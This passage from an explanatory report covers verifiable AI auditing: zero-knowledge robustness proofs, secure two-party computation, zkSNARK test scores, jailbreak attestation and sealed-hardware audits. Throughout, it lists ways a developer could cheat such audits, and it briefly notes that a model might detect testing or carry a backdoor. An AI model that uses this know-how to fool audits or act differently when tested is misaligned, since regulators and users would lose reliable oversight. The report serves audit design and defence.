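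An equal-slope point matters only if it lies inside the neuron's range. If the developer said whether each point lies below, inside or above the range, and checked the line only for those inside, each answer would give the verifier some information about the hidden range, and there could be thousands of neurons.

Zhong and colleagues avoid this with conditions that are the same in every case. For an upper line, the developer always proves that the line is on or above the curve at both ends and at the left equal-slope point. For the right equal-slope point, which they call z₂, it proves:

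(upper end of the range − z₂) × (line at z₂ − curve at z₂) ≥ 0

If z₂ is below the upper end, the first factor is positive, so the second can't be negative and the line must be on or above the curve. If z₂ is above the upper end, the first factor is negative, and the condition holds when the line is on or below the curve there. This is harmless because the neuron never receives that value.

For example, suppose a tanh neuron's input ranges from −1.5 to 0.2. CROWN draws the upper line through the curve at these two ends, with a slope of about 0.65. To the right of zero, tanh has that slope at z₂ = 0.68, which is outside the range. The first factor is −0.48 and the second is −0.08. Their product is positive, so the check succeeds, and the verifier sees only that the condition holds.

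Some valid lines would fail these conditions, so the check could reject an honest developer. Zhong and colleagues prove that this never happens with the lines CROWN chooses, but their proof assumes exact arithmetic, which PANDA doesn't use.

### What a proof costs

Zhong and colleagues timed PANDA on one processor core. The table shows averages for four of their networks. One sorts medical queries into high and low risk, and the others recognise handwritten digits. "Width" means the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

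| Network | CROWN alone | Making the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries, 2 layers, width 128, ReLU | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Digits, 3 layers, width 1,024, ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers, width 1,024, ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers, width 1,024, tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters (weights and added constants). On networks of this width, compared with running CROWN, making a proof takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long and checking one takes 20 to 50 times as long. An auditor with the weights could therefore compute the bound faster than check the proof, so the extra computation is useful only for keeping the weights secret.

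These times would be acceptable for many uses. Coding a summary by hand takes much longer than four minutes, so a hospital could wait for the proof. However, the amount of computation grows, in theory, with the cube of the width. A network ten times as wide has about 100 times as many weights and could take up to 1,000 times as long, or more than two and a half days instead of 226 seconds.

All these times come from a prototype whose components are versions that lack the zero-knowledge property. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adding this property would increase the developer's time by only a small constant factor. The prototype is good evidence that the method is fast enough, but they warn against using the prototype itself to protect secret weights.

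The full design would still reveal the number and size of the layers. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to keep these secret could pad the network with dummy layers and weights, though this would make the proof slower.

PANDA also inherits CROWN's inability to settle some claims. Depending on the network, CROWN certified 93 to 100 digits, out of up to 100 that the network recognised correctly. It certified 54 of 100 claims on the medical queries, but only 3 of 100 on a test of whether a person or a robot wrote a text. As with other robustness bounds, the uncertified claims may still be true.

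Text causes a further problem for the hospital. PANDA's distance applies to the numbers that enter the network, but a claim about typos applies to letters. Somebody has to show that every one-edit variant of a summary turns into numbers within ε of the original's. If the step from text to numbers is public, the auditor can check this by converting all the variants. If it is secret, the developer would have to include it in the proof.

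### Rounding can break the guarantee

CROWN's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but PANDA replaces exact numbers with rounded ones. Rounding can make a proof system accept a false robustness claim even when the developer follows every rule. Suppose two neurons can each lower a margin of 0.21 by up to 0.108. The worst-case margin is −0.006, so the robustness claim is false. If the proof system rounds both reductions down to 0.10, it computes a worst case of +0.01 and accepts the claim.

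PANDA's numbers are much finer than this. Most of its tests used 14 bits, which allow 16,384 values, but small errors can still build up from layer to layer. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) describes a similar loss of precision in proofs about a model's ordinary answers.

PANDA proves that the developer carried out the rounded calculation correctly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that passing this calculation makes even the rounded network robust. Proving robustness for the developer's original network, which uses ordinary computer arithmetic, would take a further step. Rounding in ordinary arithmetic is a problem for robustness bounds in general because most robustness proofs assume exact real numbers, as Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

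Zhong and colleagues instead measured how much PANDA's final bounds differed from CROWN's. On the digit networks the average difference was at most 6.33%, and with ReLU it was below 0.5%. It reached 12.6% on a tiny network where they used only 8 bits. PANDA also accepted every claim that CROWN had certified.

This is reassuring if the developer is honest, but less so if the developer is dishonest. Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified, so their test could have caught it rejecting a good claim but not accepting a bad one, which is the error that matters for soundness. The measured drift also went in both directions, so rounding probably made some of the bounds less conservative than CROWN's.

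The tests also used ordinary networks, whose weights weren't chosen to exploit rounding errors. A dishonest developer could look for weights whose rounding errors add up in its favour, and a low average error on ordinary networks doesn't rule this out.

According to Zhong and colleagues, the Azkaban system (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the possible rounding error with intervals, so the result is provably sound. In the two-neuron example, an interval method would record each reduction as lying between 0.10 and 0.11 and use the larger value. The worst case would then be −0.01, so the false claim would fail.

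Azkaban builds on DeepZono instead of CROWN. DeepZono represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the one-neuron example, x becomes 0.5 + 0.1e, where e is the unknown. DeepZono encloses ReLU between two parallel lines, here 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.05, and computes the same worst-case margin of 0.1.

DeepZono is a form of abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets of values instead of single ones. Programmers also use abstract interpretation to check software. *Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (2021) introduced the idea of proving the result of such an analysis without revealing the program.

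Zhong and colleagues report that PANDA produces proofs faster than Azkaban and that its proofs are much smaller. For a certificate, though, Azkaban's provable soundness seems worth a slower proof, since a relying party must allow for a dishonest developer. Zhong and colleagues also suggest adapting Azkaban's interval analysis for PANDA, so the two approaches might be compatible.

### Why the first system stayed small

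Yadav and colleagues built FairProof to prove that a model treats similar people alike. A bank, for example, could prove that its decision about an applicant doesn't depend on race or gender, even if other details change slightly. They reduce this to a robustness problem. For each combination of sensitive details, the bank calculates how far the other details can change without changing the decision, then takes the smallest of these distances as the result.

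FairProof calculates that distance by dividing all possible inputs into regions. Within a region, each ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is a weighted sum. The one-neuron example has two regions. Below x = 0.5 the margin is always 0.2, and above it the margin is 0.7 − x, which reaches zero at x = 0.7. The starting point is x = 0.5, so the nearest change of decision is 0.2 away.

In larger networks, a search procedure called GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and explores neighbouring regions in order of distance until it reaches a place where the decision changes. FairProof measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each region's edge, extended in all directions, because proving the exact distance to the edge would take a lot of computation. The measured distance can't exceed the true distance, so the result is a safe lower bound.

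This method scales poorly because the number of regions can double with each added neuron. FairProof works for networks with about 100 parameters. On one standard dataset, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 KB.

Zhong and colleagues compared the two systems on one of FairProof's own networks, which has hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons. PANDA made its proof in 35 seconds and FairProof in 66. FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller, at 19 KB against 4 MB, and took 0.02 seconds to check instead of 1.2. On the smallest digit network, with 20 hidden neurons, FairProof failed on all five inputs, taking more than an hour on four and needing more than 512 GiB of memory on the fifth. Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite part of FairProof that its developers never released, so the exact times are somewhat uncertain, but a better implementation wouldn't stop the number of regions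 from growing exponentially.

Another way to avoid that growth is to give up on a bound. Han (2025) proposes this in an undergraduate thesis, *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*. The developer would prove how the network behaves in simulated cases, using verifiable randomness that the developer can't rig. This takes less computation, but it gives only a statistical result about random changes, so it wouldn't protect the hospital from deliberately chosen typos.

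### From one input to a whole distribution

Each of these proofs covers one input, but a hospital needs to know whether the model is robust for future patients. If the developer picks the discharge summaries, it can pick ones that are easy to certify. Zhong and colleagues warn that developers could present certificates selectively.

One solution is to make a new proof for each person the model makes a decision about. FairProof does this by giving each customer a personal certificate alongside the model's decision. All the proofs refer to the same commitment, so the developer can't use a different model for some customers. The developer also needs to prove that each answer came from the committed model. Such proofs exist, but they are still very slow for language models. *zkComposer* (2026) measured 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that took less than a tenth of a second to generate.

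Proving every case protects each patient individually, but the hospital can't know before buying the model how often a proof will fail. To find out, an auditor would have to certify a sample of summaries and generalise from it, which is easy to get wrong. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on zero-knowledge audits in which the developer sees the test data before it commits to a model. In one attack, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution.

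In this attack, the developer constructs training data so that a model honestly trained on them does well on the audit data and badly elsewhere. The developer doesn't break the cryptography or cheat during training, so a proof of honest training wouldn't expose the attack. Standard statistical tests of whether the training data and the audit data came from the same distribution didn't expose it either.

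Luck and colleagues examined nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to the attack. Several of the six don't fully specify their protocols, but their designers suggest using public test data, which would make the attack possible. FairProof resists it because the developer has to produce a proof for each new query.

Luck and colleagues attacked audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy, but not robustness. Their method looks easy to adapt, though. A developer who knows which 1,000 summaries the auditor will use could train its classifier to have large margins around only those summaries. Every proof would be valid, but a single typo in another patient's summary could still make the classifier fail.

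Their remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. For the hospital classifier, an audit could go like this:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. Only then does the auditor draw 1,000 new summaries at random from an agreed population of patients, with the correct codes.
3. For each summary, the developer either proves that the correct answer is robust or reports that it can't. The auditor counts every missing proof as a failure.
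4. The auditor uses the Clopper-Pearson method to turn the share of proofs into a bound for the whole population.

If the developer proves 800 of the 1,000 claims, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the classifier is right and provably robust on at least 77.8% of summaries from that population. This guarantee requires a proof system with sound rounding, such as Azkaban, and holds only while future patients resemble those in the sample.

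At PANDA's speed for a four-layer ReLU network, making 1,000 proofs would take about 63 hours on one core, or one hour on 64 cores. Checking them would take less than three hours on one core, and storing them would take 17 GB. This amount of computation is practical for a network of this size.

Fresh data may be harder to supply. PANDA's inputs are public, so the developer sees all 1,000 summaries during the audit and could train its next version on them. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses test data that the developer has largely seen. Each new version therefore needs a new sample, which means showing the developer another 1,000 patients' records. Song and colleagues avoid showing the records by having both sides compute the CROWN bound jointly on private inputs, but this assumes that the developer's server follows the protocol.

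## Can the auditor's tests be hidden by cryptography as well?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's weights, but the developer has to know the test inputs to make the proof. Secure two-party computation can hide both, because it lets two parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. In the hospital case, the developer would supply the weights and the auditor a discharge summary, and neither would see what the other supplied.

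### Multiplying two secret numbers

The protocol splits every secret number into two random-looking shares, one for each party. Suppose the developer has a weight of 7 and the auditor has an input of 12, and both keep only the last two digits of every result. The developer picks a random number, 58, as its share of the weight and sends the auditor 49, because 58 + 49 = 107, which ends in 07. The auditor keeps 85 as its share of the input and sends the developer 27, because 85 + 27 = 112, which ends in 12. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret number, since the other share could be any number from 0 to 99.

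Adding is easy because each party only adds its own two shares. The developer gets 85 and the auditor gets 34 (134 without the first digit). These add up to 119, or 19 without the first digit, which is the sum of 7 and 12.

Multiplying is harder because the full product includes terms such as 58 × 85, whose factors are held by different parties. The usual solution is a Beaver triple: two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. A third party, the dealer, splits all three into shares beforehand, so neither the developer nor the auditor knows them. Here a is 30, b is 44 and c is 20, the last two digits of 1,320.

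| Number | Developer's share | Auditor's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| Input | 27 | 85 | 12 |
| a | 71 | 59 | 30 |
| b | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| c | 93 | 27 | 20 |

1. The parties use their shares to compute and reveal two differences. The weight minus a is −23, which counts as 77 when only the last two digits matter. Call it e. The input minus b is −32, which counts as 68. Call it d. Since a and b are random and secret, e and d reveal nothing about the weight or the input.
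2. The weight is a + e and the input is b + d, so their product is c + d × a + e × b + e × d. Both parties know d and e, so each can work out its part from its own shares. The developer also adds e × d.
3. The developer gets 93 + 68 × 71 + 77 × 16 + 77 × 68, which ends in 89. The auditor gets 27 + 68 × 59 + 77 × 28, which ends in 95.

The two results add up to 184, which ends in 84, the product of 7 and 12. The parties can keep these shares secret and use them in the next calculation.

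Each triple works only once. If the parties used the same a for two weights, they could subtract one revealed difference from the other and learn the difference between the weights. Real protocols work on the same principle but use 64-bit numbers and multiply whole matrices at a time.

### Computing a robustness bound on shares

Song and colleagues use this technique in SecureCROWN, a protocol that computes the same kind of CROWN bound that PANDA proves. The developer shares its weights in this way, and the auditor shares the test input, the distance ε and the two classes to compare, so the developer doesn't even learn how large a change the auditor is testing.

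At the end, each party holds one share of the lower bound on the margin. The developer sends its share to the auditor, who adds the two and learns the bound itself, not only whether it is above zero. The bound's exact value reveals a little about the weights. The developer learns nothing, not even whether its model passed.

The hard part is that CROWN treats a neuron differently depending on whether it is always on, always off or could be either. An ordinary program checks which case applies and follows the matching instructions. If the two parties did this openly, their next steps would reveal the case. Song and colleagues instead use one formula for every neuron. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of the neuron's range, the slope of its bounding lines is:

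slope = ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001)

For a range of −0.1 to 0.1, this gives almost exactly 0.5, the slope of the upper line in the earlier one-neuron example. For a range of 0.2 to 0.6 it gives almost 1, and for −0.6 to −0.2 it gives 0. The parties take the same steps in all three cases. They separate positive and negative coefficients in the same way, by applying ReLU to a matrix and to its negative. To compute ReLU, they use a pair of keys from the dealer that together test whether a hidden number is negative, without either party learning the answer.

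The 0.0001 prevents division by zero but makes the bound slightly unsound. For the range 0.2 to 0.6, the slope is 0.99983 instead of 1. At the top of the range, the upper line gives 0.5999 while the neuron outputs 0.6, so the line is slightly below the curve it should stay above. A network could therefore pass when the exact CROWN bound is a little below zero. Song and colleagues leave a provably sound version to later work.

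In tests on eight networks, SecureCROWN always gave the same verdict as ordinary CROWN. The verdicts still matched when the constant was raised to 0.1 on one network. These tests are more informative than PANDA's because they included many inputs that CROWN couldn't certify, so a false pass could have shown up. But like PANDA's, they used standard networks, not ones built to exploit the error.

### Run times

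SecureCROWN took between 0.1 and 200 seconds per run, depending on the network and the connection between the parties. The table shows how much data they exchanged and how much random data the dealer had to supply.

| Network | Time | Data exchanged | Dealer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons to 3 layers of 256 | 0.1–9.9 s | 0.8–32 MB | 39 MB–1.6 GB |
| Digits, 5 layers of 256 | 4.3 s in one test | 113 MB | 5.7 GB |
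| Small photographs, 10 layers of 200 | 151–200 s | 604 MB | 31 GB |

The largest of these networks has only about a million weights. The number of times the parties have to exchange messages grows with the square of the number of layers.

Each run also uses up fresh random data. Testing 1,000 photographs on the largest network, against one rival class each, would take 42 to 56 hours and 31 terabytes of this data from the dealer, which is slow but possible. The same audit would take minutes or hours on the smaller networks.

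The architecture has to be public, and the current version supports only fully connected networks with ReLU. Song and colleagues estimate that a simple extension to ResNet-18, a common image network, would need terabytes of traffic. Language models are further from being supported, because tight bounds on their attention layers are hard to compute even when nothing is secret.

### Who can cheat, and who can check

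SecureCROWN's security proof assumes that both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. This assumption is standard for a first version of a protocol, but it is a poor one for certification because the developer has a reason to cheat.

The developer could easily cheat. In the last step, it sends the auditor its share of the margin. If it adds 5 to that share, the margin rises by 5 and the auditor can't tell. The developer doesn't need to know the input or its own network's weaknesses to do this. It could also share the weights of a different, more robust model at the start.

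A known defence is to attach a secret authentication tag to every share, so that an altered share no longer matches its tag. Song and colleagues estimated the overhead with a general-purpose toolkit. On the digit network with five layers of 256 neurons, this protection increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.3 to 10.9 terabytes. SecureCROWN does the same task without protection in 4.3 seconds, so a specialised protected version might be fast enough, but Song and colleagues haven't built one. Tags also wouldn't stop the developer from entering the wrong model. To prevent that, the protocol would have to check that the shared weights match the developer's commitment.

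Each party also has to trust the dealer not to help the other. In the small example, a dealer who told the auditor that a is 30 would reveal the weight, because 77 + 30 ends in 07. Song and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware as the dealer, or having the two parties generate the triples themselves through another protocol.

| | Zero-knowledge proof of a bound | SecureCROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the test input | Developer and auditor | Auditor only |
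| Who can check the result | Anyone with the proof and the commitment | Auditor only |
| What a dishonest developer can do | Nothing useful, if the rounding is sound | Change the result or the model |
| What a dishonest auditor can do | Little, once the proof is public | Report any result it likes |

With SecureCROWN, a relying party has to take the auditor's word for the result. The protocol seems best suited to a hospital that wants to check a product on its own patients' records and already has a contract with the developer. It is less suitable for a public certificate.

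### Proving a test score

For the chatbot there is no practical robustness bound to compute, so certificates have to rely on test results. Cryptography can at least prove that the results came from the right model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can do this without revealing the model's weights. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover.

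The developer first publishes a hash of its weights. It runs the model on the test inputs as usual, then proves for each one that a model with that hash produces that output. It can publish all the proofs with the outputs, or make one further proof that covers them all and reveals only the score.

The second option keeps more secret, but it also hides patterns in the failures. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy hides the fact that it works much better for white men. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses 99% of harmful requests might fail mostly on one dangerous topic. An auditor could ask for a separate proven score for each topic to reveal such a pattern without publishing the answers.

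These proofs don't make the test itself any better. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model specifically for a known benchmark and then honestly serve that model to everyone. As in the hospital audit, the remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before it sees the tests. The auditor can commit to the test set as well:

1. The auditor publishes a hash of the test set and a long random string.
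2. The developer commits to its weights and filters.
3. The auditor reveals the tests and the random string to the developer.
4. The developer proves how the committed system performs on them.

The auditor's hash is most useful when several developers take the same test. Each can check that it received the test set the auditor fixed at the start, so the auditor can't give one developer easier prompts. All the developers have to commit to their models before the auditor reveals any prompts, because one developer could pass the prompts on to another.

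*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds the developer's half of this into a proof system for language models. The auditor first chooses a scoring rule and an acceptable range of scores. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor sends the test texts only after that. For a safety check, the score can measure how probable the model finds a given refusal after each harmful prompt. This takes less computation because the model processes a finished text instead of writing an answer. But it measures safety only indirectly, because if the model gives that refusal a probability of 70%, the other 30% could be differently worded refusals or detailed instructions for making a weapon.

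As with the hospital's summaries, each new version of the model needs new tests. Ordinary test questions may be easy to replace, but a new jailbreak can take an expert many hours to find, as it did in UK AISI's second test.

### What it costs to prove a language model's answers

Proofs about language models were extremely slow until recently. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219 GB key to prove a single token from nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proving a 200-token answer would take more than six days on one machine.

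*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies such proofs to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Its system, ZK-DeepSeek, splits each calculation into small pieces, proves them separately and merges the proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a much faster system and compares it with others, including zkGPT and Anthropic's FlashProve. The table's figures for those two come from that comparison.

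| System | Model | Published proving time | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 s on a CPU | Very small model by current standards |
| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 204,138 s for one matrix multiplication | No time for the whole model |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s for 512 tokens | Sum of separately timed operations |
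| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion parameters | 131 s for 512 tokens | Sum of separately timed operations |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens per second | At most 1,024 tokens at a time |

The systems ran on different machines, so small differences in their running times mean little. Wang reports more than two days for one of the many multiplications in the model, but about 95% of that time went into proofs about the weights, which Wang says the developer can reuse for later inputs. The rest would still take over two and a half hours for a text of 24 tokens.

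Some published proving times are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof might take longer. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer separately, also gives a projected time for a model the size of GPT-2.

The complete proofs that Solberg timed don't fully hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and intends the system for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, and it is fast partly because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve's commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, has no such limit.

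### The price of a 1,000-prompt test

Suppose an auditor tests the safeguards of a 13-billion-parameter chatbot with 1,000 prompts, and each prompt and its answer fit into 512 tokens. At the speed Liang and colleagues estimate, the developer would need about 36 hours (131,000 seconds) on one A100 graphics card to prove the results. If the card costs $2 an hour to rent, that is about $73. The auditor could check all the proofs in under ten minutes.

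At FlashProve's speed, the time would fall to about 2.6 hours on one newer H100 card, even with 1,024 tokens for each prompt and answer. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token. The estimate assumes that FlashProve runs just as fast with an optional setting that checks every token of an answer by a looser standard.

Either way, the computation would cost much less than paying the experts who write the attacks. Long conversations would cost more, and the developer would also have to prove what its filters did, since a proof about the language model alone doesn't cover them. Even so, cost no longer seems to be the main obstacle for models of this size.

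A harder problem is that these proofs, like PANDA's, apply to a version of the model converted to whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the converted model and the original had the same first choice of token at 86.3% of positions. One different token near the start of an answer to a jailbreak could turn a refusal into compliance. The certificate therefore covers only the converted model, so the developer has to serve that version to users.

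A dishonest developer can also exploit anything the proof doesn't cover. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated answer as valid, so in a safeguard test the developer could cut off a harmful answer after a harmless first sentence. If the proof doesn't fix the randomness used to choose tokens, the developer could also keep generating answers until it gets a refusal. Sable's proofs cover the stopping point and use randomness the server can't choose.

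In all of these systems, the developer still sees the prompts. To hide them, the two parties could compute the chatbot's answers on shares. Song and colleagues list several systems that do this for neural networks, some of which also protect against cheating parties. But a model that uses 13 billion weights for each token needs at least 13 billion multiplications per token, and the filters would have to run on shares too. The developer also couldn't read the prompts it was answering, so it would have no way to notice an auditor misusing the access.

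### Proving that an attack works without showing it

An auditor may want to prove that it has broken a model without publishing the jailbreak, for example if the developer denies the weakness or if relying parties need a warning before a fix is ready.

A cryptographic commitment is the simplest tool. If the auditor publishes a commitment to the prompt on the day it finds the jailbreak, it can reveal the prompt after the developer has fixed the weakness and prove that it had the prompt on that day. Before the reveal, the commitment is no evidence that the jailbreak works, because the auditor could have hashed any text. Even after the reveal, readers need access to the old version of the model to test the prompt.

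Security researchers face the same problem with software flaws. They can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a public program has a flaw while keeping the input that triggers it secret. The researcher writes out the program's run as a series of steps, then proves that each step follows from the last and that the run ends in a forbidden state, such as one where the program has written to memory it shouldn't touch. In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that teams it funded had produced such proofs for real software flaws.

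An auditor could try the same with an open-weight chatbot, keeping the prompt secret. South and colleagues note that their system can keep a model's inputs and outputs private. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a proof for a jailbreak of a language model.

The main difficulty is defining a successful attack. A computer can check exactly whether a program wrote to the wrong part of memory, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The two sides could agree on a judge model in advance, and the auditor could prove that the judge rated the secret answer as harmful. But judge models make mistakes, and the auditor could search for an answer that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. Normally a person would spot this by reading the answer, but nobody on the other side can read a secret one.

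The auditor could also cheat by writing the harmful instructions into the prompt and asking the chatbot to repeat them. The judge would correctly label the answer harmful, even though the chatbot had only repeated what the auditor supplied.

Testing a universal jailbreak could prevent that trick. The auditor would commit to a short secret text that it claims will make the chatbot answer any forbidden request. Someone else would then pick 20 requests at random from a long list, and the auditor would prove that adding the text to each one produced a harmful answer. A short text can't contain the answers to hundreds of possible requests, so the chatbot must have supplied most of the harmful content.

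With a closed model, the auditor can't make such a proof alone because it doesn't have the weights, but the developer's server could sign each answer together with a hash of the prompt. The auditor could then prove that the judge rates one of these signed answers as harmful. This would keep the jailbreak secret from the public, but the developer could still find it in its logs because its server processed the prompt.

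## What does running the audit in sealed hardware add?

When a developer proves a chatbot's test results in zero knowledge, it still sees the auditor's prompts. Computing the chatbot's answers on secret shares would hide the prompts, but it would be far too slow. Sealed hardware, called an enclave, can protect both the model and the prompts at close to normal speed, but everyone who relies on the audit has to trust the company that made the chip.

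### Enclaves and attestation

The processor encrypts everything an enclave keeps in memory, so the machine's owner or an administrator can't read the data even by copying that memory. Early enclaves protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which can have enough memory for a language model.

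Encryption alone wouldn't help the auditor, because the developer could run an ordinary program and claim it was an enclave. Attestation prevents this. The chip hashes the software loaded in the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The auditor compares the hash with that of the software both sides agreed on, which won't match if even one line has been changed, and then checks the signature with the chip maker's public key.

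An attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software works as intended. A genuine enclave will run the agreed program even if a bug in it sends the test prompts to the developer.

### One audit from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for audits of this kind and built a prototype. An audit goes like this:

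1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a new pair of keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. The chip signs an attestation that covers the image and the encryption key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and the auditor does the same with its tests and scoring code.
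3. The enclave decrypts and hashes what it has received. It runs the scoring code against the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
4. The scoring code returns one overall result. The chip signs a second attestation, which ties the result to the hashes of the model, the tests and the scoring code.
5. The enclave publishes the result and the attestation in a public log, then shuts down. It has no permanent storage.

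Sealed hardware stops the developer from recognising the auditor's queries and sending them to a safer system, because the developer has handed over one set of weights and can't change what happens inside the enclave. The model itself might still detect that it is being tested, though, and a backdoor works just as well inside the enclave.

In sealed hardware, the developer learns only the score, so the auditor can also reuse its tests, which it can't do after a zero-knowledge proof. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find could be used in many audits, although each score reveals a little about the tests.

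A developer that runs the machine can still suppress a bad result by cutting the connection before the result reaches the log. Schnabl and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that only block communication. The auditor should therefore count a missing result as a failure, as it would a missing proof in the hospital audit.

### Tying each answer to the audited model

The same protocol lets users check that the audited model is the one answering them. A new enclave downloads the audit's attestations from the log, loads the developer's model and hashes it. If the hash differs from the audited one, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

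Statistical tests for a swapped model need hundreds of requests and can miss rare substitutions. With signed answers, the user's software can check every answer, so it would notice even one substitution in a thousand. If the audited model gives a harmful answer, the user can also show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

For a chatbot, the attestation has to cover the filters and standing instructions as well as the weights. If the developer keeps its filters outside the enclave, it can switch them off without changing the hash. Safeguards that detect repeated misuse are harder to include, because the protocol gives every user session a fresh enclave that retains nothing from earlier sessions. This protects privacy but conflicts with the account bans OpenAI uses against slow attacks.

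Schnabl and colleagues also let a developer submit a compressed copy of its model for audit and then serve the full version. An attestation shows that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two respond to attacks in the same way. A robustness certificate should cover only the version that the enclave tested.

### From CPU to GPU

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which limited it to ordinary processors (CPUs). The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. To fit it into memory, Schnabl and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering summaries, multiple-choice questions and toxic language.

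| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the audit cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but by the prices in the table, that is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave, and the enclave's ratio is about 48. Most of the difference from the GPU comes from using a CPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

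The toxicity figures provide little evidence about robustness. Only 1.78% of the prompts in that benchmark are jailbreak attempts, or about 9 in a typical sample of 500. The compressed model in the enclave gave 12 toxic answers and the full model on the GPU gave 13, a difference far too small to show whether compression makes a model easier to attack.

GPU enclaves have since removed most of the overhead. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, and the delay comes mainly from encrypting data that passes between it and the CPU. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the overhead at about 5–7% for ordinary use. They work for Tinfoil, which provides enclave computing, so they have an interest in a low figure. Enclaves can also run larger models now. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPU enclaves couldn't combine several GPUs, but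 by June 2026 a model with about 744 billion parameters had run in one that used eight.

Proving the results of a 1,000-prompt test would take about 36 hours for a 13-billion-parameter chatbot. Running a test of the same length in an enclave would take about 45 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, at 202 tokens per second plus 7% more time for the enclave.

An enclave could save the hospital even more time. With a 10% slowdown, it could compute 1,000 CROWN bounds for a network the size of the four-layer ReLU digit network in about eight minutes, while PANDA would take 63 hours to prove them. The developer wouldn't see any patient's records. The enclave also doesn't have to convert the weights to whole numbers, which removes that source of error, although ordinary computer arithmetic still rounds.

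### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced the first audits in which a commercial model and an outside evaluator's tests were both secret. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google released in 2025. MLCommons supplied AVERI's prompts. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, provided PySyft, the program that coordinated the audits.

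In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI used PySyft with GPT-2 and public test questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this trial didn't protect anything actually confidential.

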